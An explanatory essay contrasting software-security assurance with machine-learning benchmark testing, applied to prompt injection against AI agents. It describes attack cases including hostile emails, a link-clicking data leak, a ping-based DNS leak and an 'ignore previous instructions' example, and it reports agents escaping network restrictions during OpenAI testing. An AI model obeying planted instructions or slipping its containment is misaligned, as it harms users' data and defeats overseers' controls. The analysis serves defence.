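# Why software security and machine learning disagree about acceptable assurance

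## What counts as assurance in software security and in machine learning

Software security is the practice of building computer systems that keep working as intended when someone attacks them. Machine learning is the practice of building programs that get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. People in both fields have to decide when a system is good enough to use. For decades they used different standards of evidence, which mattered little because they were mostly judging different systems. The difference matters now because of agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can take actions such as running code, browsing or sending email. Agents are a product of machine learning, and they have the kind of access to files, accounts and networks that security engineers have been trying to control since the 1960s.

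Assurance means the grounds for believing that a system will do what its makers claim. A system can be safe without any assurance if nobody has checked it, and it can fail despite extensive evidence that it is safe. Software security and machine learning differ mainly over which evidence should count.

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what needs protection. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads as data makes it act against its user's wishes. Suppose an agent is summarising someone's inbox, and a stranger has sent an email telling any AI system to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The agent may forward them, because the user's request and the stranger's instruction both reach the model as text. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed in a test, given for one attempt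 or for several. The number of attempts matters because an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

### The security tradition

Most users of a payroll program type ordinary names and numbers, but an attacker types whatever seems most likely to break it and needs only one input that works.

By 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer at the same time, and it commissioned a panel of experts to plan the necessary research. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that existing defences against outsiders were largely adequate. The unsolved problem was the "malicious user", a person with a legitimate account who could write programs and use them to take over the operating system that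 kept everybody's data apart. The designers of commercial systems had built their controls to contain accidents and had not planned for such a person.

One way to check a system was to have a "tiger team" try to break in, much as red teams and penetration testers do today. Anderson thought this poor evidence of security. What a team finds depends on who is on it. If it finds holes and the owner repairs them, nobody knows whether others remain. If it finds nothing, the most that anyone can conclude is that the security of the system is unknown. (That last case was hypothetical in 1972, since every known tiger team had got in.)

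The panel was equally hard on patching. It called the repair of known faults "futile" as a route to multilevel security, at least without a better technical foundation than the systems of the day had, and it could point to a case. After one successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system had made more than 250 changes to its operating system, spending 10 to 15 person-years on repairs and testing over six months. A second penetration exercise then succeeded with less than one person-week of effort. Anderson also gave rough prices, per system, for the options open to an owner:

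| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to a malicious user of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns and rebuilds it | $10 million | "blocked" |

On these figures, spending half a million dollars on repairs costs the attacker an extra $5,000. The prices are the panel's estimates. "Blocked" was a forecast about a kind of system that still needed years of development, made by people who were asking for the money to develop it. The story of the 250 changes is firmer evidence, but it is a single case.

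The panel wanted a reference monitor, a component that checks every requested action against a policy. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The commercial systems of the time were far too large to meet the last requirement. GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, and most of it ran with the memory checks switched off. In the study's second volume, Anderson added that designers should begin with what amounts to a threat model, writing down the intended use, the environment, the threat and who has authority to see what, because different answers produce different models of a secure system.

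Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave a general reason why testing falls short. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, which they called "a negative kind of requirement". Making a reservation is enough to show that an airline's booking program can make one, but showing that no clerk can print the passenger list without permission requires having thought of every way a clerk might try. Flaws can also go unnoticed in ordinary operation, since ordinary users do not look for improper ways in. Their glossary defines certifying a mechanism as checking its "accuracy, correctness, and completeness". Completeness is the most demanding of the three, and an average score has no equivalent to it.

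They did not believe that anyone knew how to build a system without flaws. Their eight design principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for line-by-line inspection.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: depend on secret keys, never on a secret design.
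- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, in different hands.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the permissions that the task needs.
- Least common mechanism: have users share as little machinery as possible.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit.

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a rule that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while a bug in a rule that blocks access tends to let someone in, and nobody complains. A filter that looks for bad inputs and passes everything else is a blocking rule, so its worst mistakes are also the least likely to be noticed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, meaning that a design that breaks one deserves a careful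 second look.

Buyers can rarely inspect a design themselves, so independent certification partly substitutes for their own inspection. Common Criteria (2022) is the current major revision of an international standard that government bodies in twelve countries maintain with the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Evaluators examine a product against its security target, a document that sets out the product's security claims. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each requiring more evidence than the one below. From EAL2 upwards, it also grades how capable an attacker the product should resist, using a measure called "attack potential".

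| Level | What it adds | Attack potential resisted |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification; a search for publicly known weaknesses | none stated |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design information, the developer's own test results, a vulnerability analysis | basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls against tampering during development | basic |
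| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail and the implementation of all the security functions | enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions; a more structured architecture | moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies; a layered, simple design; a deeper vulnerability analysis | high |
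| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal representations with formal correspondence between them; complete independent confirmation of the developer's tests | high |

The scale remains in use, with the same seven levels, in iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5* (2026). Each level requires a deeper examination than the one below it, and several also assume a stronger attacker. A higher level therefore does not mean that a product has more security features, and it covers only the claims in the security target. No level depends on a failure rate, so an evaluator never has to find that the product resists a set percentage of attacks, such as 99%.

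Cost limits how much assurance is practical. EAL4 is likely to be the highest level that developers can economically reach with an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis. Formal proof, which shows mathematically that a design or program has a stated property, is the strongest evidence that software security recognises, and for most of the field's history it has also been the scarcest.

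### The machine learning tradition

An evaluator can ask to see the rules inside a payroll program. A trained image classifier has no such rules, only a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it will recognise a spaniel. So machine learning researchers split their data in two, train the model on one part, then test it on the other and count its mistakes.

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known defence of working this way in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), where he described two cultures among people who draw conclusions from data. Data modellers assume that a particular random process produced the data and work with a model of it, while algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for whatever procedure predicts well. According to the data scientist Will Koehrsen, data modellers check how closely the model fits the data, if they check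 at all, whereas algorithmic modellers choose the model that predicts most accurately in validation, whether or not anyone can explain it. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and himself in the other 2%, and he blamed the majority's habits for "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions". Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalled that Breiman made this complaint because he had watched computer scientists in the 1990s largely ignore traditional statistics, plunge ahead with inventive methods and often succeed.

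Breiman was arguing with other statisticians, and his argument did not concern malicious users, but the position he defended makes successful prediction a good enough reason to rely on a model whose inner workings nobody understands. Anderson's panel held that a security mechanism nobody could fully analyse left no basis for certifying the system. These views seem hard to reconcile when applied to the same component.

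Held-out testing became a standard of proof across machine learning through shared benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this to the disappointment of DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of early artificial intelligence. Researchers had promised to solve translation and object recognition within months or years. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. The results fell far short of these goals, and DARPA had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which researchers work on one concrete problem with public training data and their systems are tested on unseen data.

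According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a researcher named Jelinek had also been driving the framework since the mid-1980s, in response to an influential criticism that the appeal of theory was misleading the field about actual performance. With DARPA's sponsorship and data from IBM, the framework spread through speech recognition and machine translation. Researchers were already splitting data by then, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that reusing the same split datasets as benchmarks for everyone changed the field.

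A machine learning benchmark consists of a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and test sets, a metric and a public ranking. In MNIST, an early and famous benchmark, the task is to identify the digit in a small greyscale image of handwriting. Current methods identify about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and researchers consider the benchmark solved. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that a new method now gains acceptance largely by outperforming the previous best on a relevant benchmark.

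The statistics behind a score are simple. For a model *f* and a test set of *n* examples, each an input *x* with a correct answer *y*, the score is the average loss

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where the loss ℓ can be as plain as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What people want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over everything that the same source could ever produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that together entitle a researcher to treat the first number as an estimate of the second:

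- the test data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them;
- the test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the same one that the claim is about;
- there are enough of them.

Weaker assumptions about the test data are sometimes enough, but they widen the error margins. A test score supports conclusions about inputs from the same distribution as the test data, and extending them to other inputs requires a further argument.

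Practitioners have not followed the conditions strictly. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt explains that under statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test set private. Instead, they put it on the internet, where model builders downloaded it and competed on it for years. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning", Hardt wrote. Yet the practice worked better than the theory suggested it should. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet, the image benchmark behind the advances of the 2010s, also tended to rank higher on many other datasets. The order held even when researchers retrained the main models from scratch on a collection of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

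The scores themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Decades of benchmarking reasonably support the claim that model A is better than model B, but give much less support to the claim that model A will be right 99% of the time in a new setting. A laboratory deciding whether to release an agent needs something like the second claim. According to Hardt, even the rankings have become less dependable since developers started training models on huge, barely curated collections of web text. Outsiders can't be sure what data a model was trained on, and a weaker model may rank higher because it trained on more material like the test.

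### One error in a thousand

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its email agent to stop hostile messages. In a test on a large random sample of such messages, the filter lets through 1 in 1,000, so it is 99.9% reliable. If the previous filter missed 1 in 100, a benchmark would correctly show a tenfold improvement. If 10,000 more hostile messages arrive from the same source as the sample, about ten will get through.

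An attacker has no reason to send messages from that source at random, or to stop at one. Even if the attacker only keeps trying new messages of the same general sort, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance reaches 50% at 693 messages and 95% at 2,995, which would take about fifty minutes to send at one a second. The attacker can then send the message that worked to 10,000 of the company's customers. If the filter always classifies the same input the same way, all 10,000 copies get through, even though the 99.9% figure is still correct for the population that the testers sampled.

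Freiesleben and Zezulka's second condition has failed because the inputs no longer come from the test distribution. A larger sample would not help, since it would only give a more precise average over that distribution, and the attacker can choose inputs from outside it.

A lower error rate still helps. If the filter missed 1 message in 10,000, the same attacker would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance, or a little over eight hours, and somebody might notice. Security engineers have long reasoned like this in some settings. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed it as the "work factor", the effort needed to get round a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder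 also warned that work factors are hard to estimate for many protection mechanisms, because the attacker can look for a mistake in the implementation instead of guessing.

Some of the example's assumptions favor the attacker, who can see which messages got through, while nobody watches the failed attempts and the filter stays unchanged after the first theft. The assumption that the attacker doesn't learn from refusals has the opposite effect, since a competent attacker would learn from each one and probably need far fewer than 2,995 tries. How much this matters depends on what the filter protects. For ordinary spam, 99.9% is excellent, because a miss wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time. If the agent can pay invoices, a single miss may cost more than the filter ever saved.

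### Neither culture is uniform

Not all security engineers follow the 1975 principles. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Commercial software companies routinely ship products with undiscovered flaws and patch them when someone finds them. Anderson's panel called more or less this approach futile, but it had military secrets in mind. Few vendors of office software would pay to redesign a product from the ground up, or find customers who would. The industry has in effect decided to tolerate some number of unknown flaws. This is closer to machine learning researchers' acceptance of a residual error rate than security people tend to admit, although software vendors usually haven't measured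 their rate.

Machine learning has had its own dissenters. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science (2022)* recommends the common task framework, with a secret test set and impartial organisers, but warns that communities which adopt it can focus on one accuracy metric and neglect other desirable properties of a model. Researchers in the subfield of adversarial machine learning study inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail. Like Anderson, they start by assuming a person who picks the worst input available.

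## The argument over whether security thinking applies to trained models

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, thinks that most defences against it are far from adequate. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he wrote that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". His example was a company that trains a model on past injection attempts until it detects 99% of new ones. Attackers will look for the 1% it misses. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he gives the same failing grade to commercial products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

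People who argue about the 99% figure are often arguing about different things. They may disagree about whether anyone is attacking the system, whether its mistakes can be undone, or whether the figure describes one control or all the defenses combined. Nearly all of them cite SQL injection, an older attack on databases that has a complete fix.

### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose an online shop lets its staff look up orders by surname. A careless programmer writes the command as text with a gap in it, and the program pastes in whatever someone types. For Smith, the database receives:

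`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks tell the database where the name starts and stops. An attacker who gets to the search box types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, and the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the attacker gets everyone's orders. The database ran the query as written, and nothing in the text showed that the programmer and the attacker had written different parts of it.

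Rejecting any input that contains a quotation mark would also reject customers named O'Brien, and the programmer would still have to guess what else an attacker might type. A parameterised query removes the need to guess. The program first sends the command with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`, and the database works out which table and column to search and what comparison to make. The program sends the surname separately, and the database treats it only as a value to compare with the surnames in the table. If the attacker sends the same string as before, the database looks for a customer whose surname is `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

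The fix also works against attacks not yet invented, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. A single argument about how the database reads commands covers every possible surname, and so meets Saltzer and Schroeder's "negative kind of requirement".

The fix for SQL injection still took a long time to spread. The flaw dates from the 1990s, and David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in the agency's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Default settings improved only after another decade of break-ins and data leaks, and the flaw is now rare.

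### Why a language model has no such fix

An agent that summarises email receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything in the sequence so far, adds a token and repeats. A stranger's email enters that calculation in the same way as the user's request. The model has no earlier stage that settles what to do before the email arrives, as a database does when it reads a command with a placeholder in it.

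Developers use special markers to show the model where the user's text begins and ends, and they train it to give some parts of its input more authority than others. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and the model learns only a tendency to respect them, whereas a database follows a rule.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines how well the labels work. Willison summarised the paper in June 2026. The researchers found that models judge who is speaking partly by the style of the text. If a user writes in the clipped style of a model's private reasoning, the model may treat the text as its own reasoning. When the researchers reworded such passages to remove the style but keep the meaning, the average success rate of the attacks in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. One of the affected models was gpt-oss-20b,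 a small open model, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest systems. The dependence on style is the more important finding, because a surname passed to a parameterised query cannot become a command, whatever style it is written in.

A placeholder for a language model is hard even to define. A database can look up a surname without the surname affecting what kind of search it runs, but an assistant summarizing an email has to let the email affect what it writes. Sometimes the user even wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as those on a form it is filling in. The model would have to let text influence it in some ways but not others, and Willison writes that nobody knows how to make it do so reliably.

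The NCSC had been more hopeful about the comparison with SQL injection, saying in 2023 that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes (2025). David C now calls the comparison dangerous, because web developers who believe it will expect a fix of the same kind. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't repair this one and should instead make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he argues, it may not be a good use for a language model.

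He writes only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan are less consistent in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). They call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", and a paragraph later they say nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel could be immune. The evidence supports the second statement. The shared channel explains why nobody can offer a guarantee today, but it doesn't prove that training could never make a model extremely hard to fool.

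### Whether anyone is attacking

Security people have long claimed that their work requires an unusual way of thinking. Schneier (2008) illustrated this in *The Security Mindset* with a toy ant farm he once opened with a friend. The box held a card to send off for ants instead of the ants themselves. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, while Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

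*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this idea to AI. In this fictional dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a security professional asks a philanthropist to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make the program misbehave. A random input then has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad. Testers trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, and the program would get a perfect score on any feasible held-out test. Someone who understands the program may still be able to construct a bad input directly.

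Yudkowsky's security professional uses a file of passwords to distinguish "ordinary paranoia" from a security mindset. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so he hides it, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Adding more hidden keys helps little, because whatever lets the thief read the first will probably let the thief read the seventh. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the results. This design doesn't depend on the file staying secret, although a careful designer still hides it as a second line of defence.

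The arithmetic and the advice about passwords are right. But the hash and the parameterised query exist because someone found a design that made a risky assumption unnecessary. Nobody has found such a design for the inside of a language model, and the dialogue gives no reason to expect one.

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (March 2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that machine learning is its own kind of thing, and that intuitions from computer security or rocket science mislead people about it. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. They can double the size of a model and it will usually work, and often become more robust, but doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks makes the rocket explode. These are good reasons not to expect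 training to be as fragile as cryptography. But they have little bearing on what an attacker can do to a finished model, since a network that survives having its layers swapped may still follow instructions in a hostile email.

Pope's better argument is about attackers. He accepts that a defence which blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But he thinks a training technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution. His reason is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, doesn't adapt to get round the technique.

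The 99% here is a share of attempts to train a model, while Willison's is a share of attacks on a deployed model. A model that Pope counts as a success could have excellent values and still mistake a stranger's instruction for its user's. Pope acknowledges that some users will search for inputs that make a deployed model misbehave, and writes that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, held up in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever prompter. So he and Willison largely agree about an agent that reads strangers' email.

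Pope and Yudkowsky still disagree about training. According to the dialogue, the danger comes less from having an adversary than from optimisation, meaning any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designers never considered. Gradient descent, which is such a process, may find ways to score well that nobody intended. Pope answers that a search that doesn't react to the designer's precautions is a much easier problem than an opponent who does. If training produced a misaligned AI, that AI would be an adversary, and he thinks researchers should concentrate on not producing one. Yudkowsky shares that goal but expects it to be much harder to achieve. Their disagreement doesn't affect the case of prompt injection, where the adversary is a person who can read about a defence and respond to it.

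Pope also points out that security researchers learn a lot from breaking things because they can tell when they have succeeded, while alignment researchers often can't agree on what a failure means. Prompt injection belongs with security by that test too, since anyone can check whether the agent forwarded the invoices.

### One control or the whole system

When Willison says that 99% is not enough, someone usually replies that no security measure works 100% of the time. He answered in June 2025 that parameterised queries protect his systems completely against SQL injection. If he forgets to use one and a user reports it, he can fix the mistake and have complete protection again.

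In a 2026 essay on his website, Martin Alderson makes the distinction more precise. No sane person claims that a whole system is 100% secure, he writes, but the patch for a known vulnerability has to work every time. If a fix for SQL injection worked 99.99% of the time, he would call it "a vulnerability with extra steps". Alderson was writing after agents escaped from test environments at leading AI laboratories that summer. He blames the escapes on a habit of treating security like AI safety, where developers rely on classifiers and training that stop most bad requests and also block some good ones. His evidence for that habit is a post by one engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and remarks he has heard or read from people at other laboratories. That is thin support for a claim about a whole industry's culture, but his point about fixes doesn't depend on it.

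A hole in Claude's web browsing shows what it means for a fix to work every time. As Willison described it in July 2026, Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned. A hostile page might tell Claude to add the user's private details to an address and visit it, but ordinary code would block the request however persuasive the page was. Then Ayush Paul noticed that the code also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice asking AI assistants to spell out their user's name by clicking the links. He got the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the permission to follow such links, which closed the route however the notice was worded. If Anthropic had instead trained the model to distrust Paul's notice, attackers could still have tried others. However,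 the original rule had also looked complete until Paul found the gap.

"Every time" is still too strict as a description of what security engineers accept. They accept 128-bit encryption keys even though a thief has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing one on the first try. In Alderson's own comparison, researchers found that they could recover keys from AES, a standard encryption method, by measuring tiny differences in how long the computer took. Although the attack needed hundreds of millions of measurements, manufacturers brought out new hardware and algorithms to stop it. That number is vastly smaller than 2¹²⁸, which is what an attacker faces if guessing is the only option. Security engineers seem to accept a small chance of failure when attackers can't find a clever way to increase it, a condition that the 99.9% email filter doesn't meet.

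Willison and Alderson both assume that someone has decided where the control should go. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say AI developers usually put it in the wrong place. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), their essay in AI as Normal Technology, argues that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link, as thousands of legitimate emails do. The harm is in the linked page, which a model asked to write the email never sees. To avoid writing any phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of bad web addresses, which can be used to check emails when they arrive.

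They write mainly about people who misuse a model, and say the argument applies "less strongly" to prompt injection. That seems right. A model reading an inbox can often see evidence of an attack. An email that asks for the last ten invoices is suspicious on its face, and training can teach a model to be wary of it. But the text can't prove who wrote it or what that person has a right to ask for. The mail server and the company's list of employees, which are outside the model, provide better evidence of both. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to ruling out safety measures in either the model or the system around it in advance, because some work best in each. For prompt injection the two essays are compatible, because developers can train the model to resist and still not let the system's safety depend on that training.

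### Whether the harm can be undone

Shops stay in business even though their employees sometimes fall for scams. OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams since at least December 2025, when it wrote that the problem, like scams, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the idea, explaining that real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access. In one attack, outside researchers emailed a ChatGPT user about restructuring materials. The email's routine action items included a statement that the user's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests that used one particular request from the user. Filters tend to miss such messages because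 detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI therefore compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so ordinary software limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a person in the same job would have, and build those.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* had already objected to the comparison in December. It argued that phishing exploits human inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a flaw in the product, which the vendor is responsible for fixing. This is a fair point about who should pay for the damage, but it doesn't show that a refund limit works less well when the worker is a machine.

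The differences that Schneier on Security describes are more awkward for OpenAI. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. Hardly any worker would do it. People stop when something feels wrong, take extra care over things they can't reverse, and can say they need to ask the boss. Current models tend to just make the decision themselves. People do fail, sometimes terribly, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. But that caller had to persuade one manager at a time, over a long phone call, and couldn't send one successful message to thousands of targets.

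Suppose a shop's agent can approve refunds of up to $50, receives 10,000 fraudulent requests a month, and wrongly approves 1% of them. The shop loses up to $5,000 a month, which may be less than it saves on wages. Companies reasonably think about spam filters and shoplifting in the same way. If fraudsters then find a wording that always works and share it, the monthly loss could rise to $500,000. But if the shop's software also stops all refunds for the day once they reach $1,000, the shop can lose at most $30,000 in a 30-day month, whatever the fraudsters discover. The shop can tolerate the agent's mistakes because the daily limit always holds. OpenAI's comparison with staff therefore depends on a control that has to meet Willison's standard.

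Some losses can't be capped by anything like a daily limit. The Decoder describes an attack, found in OpenAI's own testing, in which a user asked an agent for an out-of-office reply and a hidden instruction in the inbox made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The user could explain that mistake the next day, but nobody can take back a medical record or a trade secret once a stranger has read it, and a single message may contain everything worth stealing.

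In June 2026, Willison wrote about a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts by email failed to get a secret out of an AI assistant. The result surprised him, and he credited the AI laboratories' training with making such attacks much harder. He still wouldn't recommend a production system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

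## Design rules and proofs that do not depend on trusting the model

The shop's daily refund limit works because the code that enforces it never reads what the customer wrote. To rely on the limit, the owner needs to know that every refund passes through that code and that the code adds up the refunds correctly. Security engineers trust arguments like this, based on a system's structure, more than any test score because they also cover attacks nobody has tried.

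### How a reference monitor handles a request

The refund limit is a very small reference monitor, the component that Anderson's panel wanted in 1972. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a larger one for AI agents. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and are mainly concerned with research assistants that read papers, search private files and send email. The developer starts by writing a finite list of the actions that an agent can request. Every request then goes through three steps:

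1. The model proposes an action from the list and fills in the details, such as an email's recipient and text. It can't operate the email program itself.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks the proposal against the policy. It uses facts that the model can't change, such as who the user is and how sensitive the data is, and it answers either "allow" or "deny".
3. If the answer is "allow", another ordinary program carries out the action.

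Suppose the assistant reads a PDF with hidden text telling it to email the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers, to a stranger. In the worst case the trick works perfectly, and the model proposes exactly that email. But the key carries the label "confidential", and the policy forbids emailing confidential material unless someone has explicitly released it. The program denies the request and records the attempt. (This assumes that the label stays attached to the key after the model has read it, which turns out to be hard to arrange.)

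Bhattarai and Vu write the decision as a function σ that takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. They prove that if σ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action, then no model output can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. The theorem nearly restates its own conditions. Most of the work is in showing that a particular system meets them, including that no action can bypass the monitor and that the agent cannot alter it. The policy must also forbid what its owner wants forbidden, which the theorem does not establish.

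Bhattarai and Vu argue against relying on training instead, much as Willison does, because "probabilistic compliance is not compliance". They also offer an impossibility result. If trusted instructions and untrusted text reach a model in one stream of tokens, and the system can tell them apart only by their content, then an attacker can write some text that has a chance above zero of passing for an instruction. The proof is only a sketch, and a chance above zero can still be tiny, like the chance of guessing a 128-bit key. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training alone can't give a guarantee, and the result doesn't provide an estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

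The monitor's guarantee also covers only actions that the policy forbids. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful message, and so can an agent acting for that person.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, applies the same reasoning to agents that people already use. The researchers want developers to treat the model as an operating system treats a program that might be hostile. Good training can reduce how much the other defences have to stop, but security must not depend on it alone. The researchers examined eleven attacks on AI products, published in 2024 and 2025, and asked which of five security principles each violated.

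| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker can't alter the parts that security depends on | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, without exception | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information doesn't reach places that the policy excludes | 11 |
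| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 |

One of the eleven came from a small gap in the approval rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Pinging a computer by name requires looking the name up first. A hidden instruction in a code file could make the agent put a stolen password into the name, and the lookup would then send the password to the attacker.

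The researchers made this classification themselves after the fact, and it leaves room for judgement. Their written accounts of two attacks list violations that their table omits. They also argue only that the principles could have stopped the attacks; rebuilding the products and attacking them again would give stronger evidence. Some of the remedies also have serious drawbacks. In one attack, a web page led an agent to copy a malicious command and paste it into a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. The researchers propose forbidding such copying without the user's consent, but they admit that this would restrict the agent and leave the user to make security decisions.

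They list three problems that nobody has solved:

- making a language model provably keep instructions separate from data, or even agreeing on a precise definition of doing so;
- turning a request in ordinary language into a formal policy that permits what the task needs and nothing more;
- tracking which parts of a model's output came from which of its inputs.

The tracking problem affects the SSH key example. Suppose an assistant reads a private calendar and a public web page, then writes a sentence. Nobody can tell how much of the sentence came from each, so a cautious system has to label it both private and untrusted. After a few more steps, almost everything carries every label, and the labels no longer help the monitor decide anything. The researchers call this label explosion.

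Some critics expect capable agents to break out of whatever contains them. During training and evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, agents got round network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. The researchers reply that complete mediation had failed, because the service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. This explains the escape but doesn't make the next one much easier to prevent, because someone has to find every such service before an agent does.

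### CaMeL and the meeting notes

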